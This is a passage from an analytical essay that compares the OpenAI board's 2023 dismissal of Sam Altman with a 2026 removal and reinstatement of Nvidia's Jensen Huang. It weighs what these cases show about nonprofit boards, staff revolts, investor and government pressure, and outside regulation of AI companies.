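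On 17 November Jones said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, and the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, repeated this on television the same day. The directors voted on 22 November to take him back and announced it the next morning, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). WPXI's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*, an Associated Press story, confirms that all ten directors voted for his return, eleven days after they unanimously accepted his resignation.

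| Company | Who chose the directors | Who wanted the founder out | Who took over | How long the removal lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 1985 | Shareholders | The board and the chief executive | Sculley, already chief executive | More than eleven years |
| Uber, 2017 | Shareholders | Major investors | Khosrowshahi, after two months | For good |
| OpenAI, 2023 | The directors themselves | Four of six directors | Murati, then Shear, both interim | Five days |
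| Nvidia, 2026 | Shareholders | The board | Kress, interim | Eleven days |

Nvidia's reversal makes it hard to blame the nonprofit form alone for what happened at OpenAI. Huang had no special voting shares and owned about 3.6 per cent of the company, according to CNA's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid deepening scandal*, so he could not outvote the other shareholders. Altman had no special voting shares either. 凤凰网's *罢免AI巨头CEO不容易* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal analysis, blamed a cult of the founder that venture capitalists have encouraged for 15 years.

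The nonprofit form may still have made it easier for the board to dismiss Altman and harder to make the dismissal last. Directors elected by investors would probably not have dismissed him two weeks before an $86 billion tender was due to close. But OpenAI's investors had no votes, and the value of their interests seemed to depend on Altman, so the directors could not call on powerful owners for the kind of support seen at Uber.

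### Why so few cases cannot settle the matter

Two of these four removals lasted and two did not. If the nonprofit form made no difference and chance decided which two failed, OpenAI would still be one of the failures half the time. The comparison is therefore almost useless as a statistical test of whether nonprofit boards are weaker.

Adding more companies helps only a little. Entrepreneur Middle East listed seven founders who lost control of technology companies, in an article that seems to date from before Huang's return. The seven were Jobs, Kalanick, Altman, Huang, Adam Neumann of the office company WeWork, Jack Dorsey of Twitter, and Elon Musk, whose board at PayPal replaced him while he was travelling. Dorsey got his job back after seven years, and Neumann and Musk never did. Only Altman and Huang returned within two weeks. If two of the seven had been picked at random for a quick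 return, Altman would have been one of them about 29 per cent of the time.

Both quick returns came at AI companies during the AI boom. If the two failures had occurred at random, the chance that they would involve that pair of companies would have been 1 in 21. This seems to support an explanation based on the AI boom more than one based on nonprofit control. But it is easy to find a feature that two cases share once their outcomes are known, and Altman and Huang also both had staff who liked them and companies that were growing very fast.

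The two returns may not be independent either. Huang's supporters knew that Altman had come back, which may have encouraged them to try. Journalists also tend to choose famous cases, and there is no list of founders whom directors wanted to dismiss but didn't dare to. Board advisers interviewed for Hindustan Times' *The Latest Chapter in Corporate America’s Rocky History With Boardroom Romance* also cautioned, when discussing Huang, that whether leaders keep their jobs depends on the circumstances of each case.

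OpenAI's board also differed from an ordinary one in several ways. It was small and inexperienced, it acted in secret, and the company's largest investor could run OpenAI's models. A single case can't show which of these differences mattered.

### A workable power, badly used

Murati and the WilmerHale review criticised the directors' process, and Keach Hagey's book blames their failure to persuade executives and employees. On this view, the directors could have won if they had checked their evidence, chosen a successor who supported them and explained their reasons publicly.

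The best evidence for this reading is that the directors could have avoided many of their mistakes without any new legal power. For example, they could have secured Murati's support and told Nadella their reasons.

Other founders' departures partly support the point about successors. Sculley was already running Apple when Jobs lost his division. PayPal's board named Peter Thiel when it removed Musk, so staff knew at once who was in charge. Uber is a counterexample, but its major investors were united behind the change, and a board without that support would presumably need a successor more.

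Boards can also create this problem years in advance. By the time the directors wanted Huang gone, he had around 60 executives reporting to him and no obvious successor. Charles Elson, a corporate-governance scholar at the University of Delaware, said in the Hindustan Times article that someone will always insist a genuinely talented leader must stay, and asked what happens when that leader dies or falls ill.

 

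Nvidia is also the best evidence against this reading, because its directors avoided several of the old OpenAI board's mistakes. They were unanimous, they had hired outside lawyers, and their interim chief executive publicly defended their decision. The public knew roughly what the allegations were. The directors still reversed themselves five days after ruling out a reversal. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”*, reported that Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale, who has studied boards for five decades, had never seen a weaker one. Kahn (2026), in *Incompetent or pragmatic?*, found that some governance experts called the board incompetent, while others thought it had little choice.

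Nvidia's directors also made mistakes, so theirs isn't a clean test of good procedure. They backed Huang on a Sunday and forced him out on the Wednesday, before their lawyers had finished the inquiry, and gave no official reason. His supporters complained in a petition that he might have lost his job "without due process", as CBS News' *Petition to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* reported. WilmerHale had criticised OpenAI's old board for something similar. No board in this comparison finished an inquiry, published its findings and then dismissed a popular founder, so nobody knows how well that would work.

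Better preparation would also have meant telling people who might warn Altman. OpenAI's directors had no votes to spare, so there was a real risk that a warning would end the attempt before it began.

### Did staff and investors correct a mistake?

Taylor has pointed to the staff's overwhelming support for Altman, and Murati thinks OpenAI would probably have imploded if she had not acted. When Huang returned, the investor Bill Ackman wrote that "the wisdom of the crowd prevails", and Musk wrote that "the mistake has been corrected". Musk evidently doesn't think crowds are always right about chief executives, since earlier that year he had been asking a court to remove Altman.

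There is a good argument for this reading. Hundreds of people had worked with Altman, while three part-time directors relied heavily on a file that one colleague had compiled without checking most of it. They had not let Altman answer it. When a board acts on evidence like that, it is useful if someone can make it reconsider.

OpenAI's later record also supports this reading. By September 2026 the charity's stake was worth close to $200 billion. That month OpenAI delayed its latest model over safety concerns, which Toner called "a good decision on their part" in an interview (WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, 2026). If Altman cared only about growth, he probably wouldn't have accepted the delay, although it isn't clear from the interview who made the decision.

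But most of the staff had no way of knowing what Altman had told the board, so they could not correct a mistake about it. A crowd is also most reliable when its members judge separately, and OpenAI's employees could all see who else was signing the letter.

Altman's part in the campaign is also disputed. He has said that he was going to accept the dismissal until other people fought back. The New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi, described a more organised effort. It reported that Altman flew home to San Francisco on the day of his dismissal and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He told the reporters that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

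Huang's allies were organised as well. According to People Matters' *Nvidia employees rally behind Jensen Huang*, the Financial Times reported that they were assembling a "war room" of Silicon Valley executives and planned to seek the White House's support. An organised campaign can still be right, but its result is harder to treat as the spontaneous verdict of people who knew the facts.

Investors' approval is a poor measure of whether a board was right to distrust someone. Nvidia's shares rose by as much as 37 per cent on the day Huang returned. Lucian Bebchuk, who heads Harvard Law School's programme on corporate governance, said the fall in the share price and President Trump's support had put substantial pressure on the directors. He also said they had not explained why they now believed Huang when he had not been candid with them earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s board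 was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers*. Shareholders can reasonably prefer a talented chief executive who misleads his directors to an honest one who earns them less, but a charity with a duty to humanity can't make that choice on the basis of earnings.

Another reading is that the board was right both to dismiss Altman on Friday and to take him back on Tuesday. By then it had to choose between taking him back and losing most of OpenAI's staff to Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, the employee who signed the staff letter because she feared that Microsoft would care even less about safety, was judging that choice and not the decision to dismiss him.

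### Outside law

Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under commercial pressure. Toner repeated the point on the Decoder podcast in November 2026, about a week before Huang resigned. She said she would "of course" vote to dismiss Altman again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. Infobae reported that when asked whether Altman was trustworthy, she said her position was clear, but that people are in pretty bad shape if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that involve more people and perspectives.

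She was more specific in an interview with Swiss radio, SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*. She said that hardly anyone controls AI companies at present, and that they should have to disclose what they are doing, how they make decisions and what risks they see. She also said they should have to let independent auditors test their systems and check whether the companies do what they claim.

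Rules like these would have helped OpenAI's old board with part of its problem. An auditor could have told the directors whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review, so they would not have needed Murati's screenshots. Auditors would have been much less helpful in uncovering Altman's interest in the Startup Fund or what he had told one director about another.

Others with opposite opinions of Altman have reached a similar conclusion. Marcus (2026), in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, called for outside review of Altman's decisions because he would not want Altman alone to decide whether to release a model that could enable a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Altman said in April 2026 that people shouldn't "have to trust a single person to get every decision right" (quoted in The Western Journal's *Top Tech CEO Gives Anything But Straight Answer*). He was speaking about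 democratic access to AI, not proposing that regulators be able to overrule him.

Public officials have had more success than the old board did. The attorneys general of Delaware and California won concessions over OpenAI's restructuring, and the charity kept its power to choose the company's directors. Staff could not undo that by threatening to resign. California's attorney general also subpoenaed Nvidia on 19 November to find out whether its chips or confidential information had reached China. Nvidia's directors could reinstate Huang but could not withdraw the subpoena, and after his return the attorney general's office said those questions were still open.

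But a government can also intervene on the chief executive's side. Trump said that he had spoken to Nvidia's board "directly and indirectly" and that "the board decided to do what we wanted to do". John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, said the board looked as if the White House were running it. Constantz quotes Michael Useem of the Wharton School, who could not think of another case in which a president or his officials had asked for a particular person to run a company. The administration was itself divided, since Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called for Nvidia to hire its next chief executive from outside.

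The president's phone calls did not have the force of law, and he did not have to give reasons, follow a procedure or defend his view before a judge, as a regulator usually would. But the people who would enforce a law on AI companies work for governments that also want those companies to do well, so outside control would be only as independent as those people are.

Toner herself described another difficulty when she told NPR in September that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely, and that all the companies are improvising. Regulators and auditors would have to improvise too. They could check fairly easily whether a company had carried out a promised review, but judging whether the review was any good would be much harder. That is an argument for starting with disclosure, as Toner does, but it leaves open whether outsiders would make better decisions about releasing a model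 than a well-informed board.

### Would an explanation have moved the staff?

The reading that the board failed because it handled the dismissal badly depends heavily on whether the directors could have prevented the staff revolt. If the staff would have revolted whatever the directors said, better evidence and a better announcement would have made little difference.

The signatories complained that the board had given no evidence, and some of them were presumably sincere. But the two who knew the evidence best, Murati and Sutskever, did not need an explanation. Murati had told the directors about problems with Altman, and Sutskever had told Altman he was fired. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which discusses Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, described it as puzzling that Murati was the first to sign the letter and that Sutskever signed too. They signed because they feared that OpenAI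 would collapse, and facts about Altman's candour would not have removed that fear.

An explanation did not have to convince everyone, however, because a small change of opinion can have a large effect if it comes before people start copying each other. In the invented company of 100 employees used earlier, with jobs guaranteed elsewhere, twenty people signed immediately and their signatures drew in the next thirty, who valued signing at 45 points. Suppose an explanation lowers the value of signing by 10 points for everyone. The first twenty still sign, but the next thirty now value signing at 35 points and face an expected loss of 40, so they hold back. The letter gets twenty signatures instead of ninety.

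Nvidia is a rough comparison, since its employees could read the allegations against Huang in the newspapers. The petition's organisers counted about 10,000 employees among more than 200,000 signatures. They had earlier put 8,800 employees at about one in five of the workforce, so their final count suggests that a little under a quarter signed, compared with about 95 per cent at OpenAI. The Nvidia figure may be too high, because some people named on the list said they had not signed, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Board Warned of ‘Irreplaceable’ Talent Loss in Employee Letter*.

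Knowing the reasons may have kept some of Nvidia's staff from signing. But Nvidia had more than fifty times as many employees as OpenAI, nobody had promised them all jobs elsewhere, and they could sell shares on the open market without waiting for a tender offer. Any of these differences could explain why a smaller proportion signed. The comparison also supports the opposite conclusion, because Huang returned even though most of his employees never signed.

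### Would Microsoft have made its offer anyway?

Nadella's conduct suggests that Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff depended in large part on events the board could have influenced. If Microsoft would have made the offer however well the board had behaved, the directors could hardly have won. But Nadella publicly supported Murati at first, and hiring the staff was not his preferred outcome. If Murati had defended the dismissal and the senior researchers had stayed, he would have had little reason to spend an estimated $25 billion on moving the staff to Microsoft.

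However, he approached Altman on Saturday morning, long before the staff letter. Altman and Brockman were free by then, and Microsoft would have been foolish to let a competitor have them. Even a well-run dismissal would probably have led to an offer to Altman, and to Brockman if he had still resigned. But better handling might have prevented the promise of jobs for everyone, which made the staff's threat credible.

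Events at Nvidia limit how much this can prove about AI companies in general. Nvidia's directors gave way even though no rival is reported to have offered jobs to its whole workforce. A falling share price and a president's support seem to have been enough. So even without Microsoft's offer, a board in OpenAI's position might have given way to other pressure.

### Was the charge sound?

The claim that staff and investors corrected a mistake depends on this more than the other readings do. The sworn evidence, such as two former directors' testimony about ChatGPT's launch, supports the board's public wording fairly well. Toner also told SRF that the directors were not getting the information they needed to do their job, and that they could not do it without trusting the chief executive.

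The harsher claim in Sutskever's memo, a "consistent pattern of lying", is less well supported, because it requires proof that Altman knew his statements were false. He denies trying to deceive the board, and no court has ruled on whether he did. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the board was mistaken about Altman's candour, but it does show that the directors voted before they had done enough to rule out a mistake.

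Even a sound charge would not have been enough to keep Altman out. Part of the case against Huang was undisputed, because he admitted to his staff that he had been unfaithful after denying it to colleagues. Sarin pointed out that none of the underlying facts had changed when Nvidia's directors took him back. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO following unanimous vote by company board* reports that the directors said they were satisfied with his "candor" when they announced his return.
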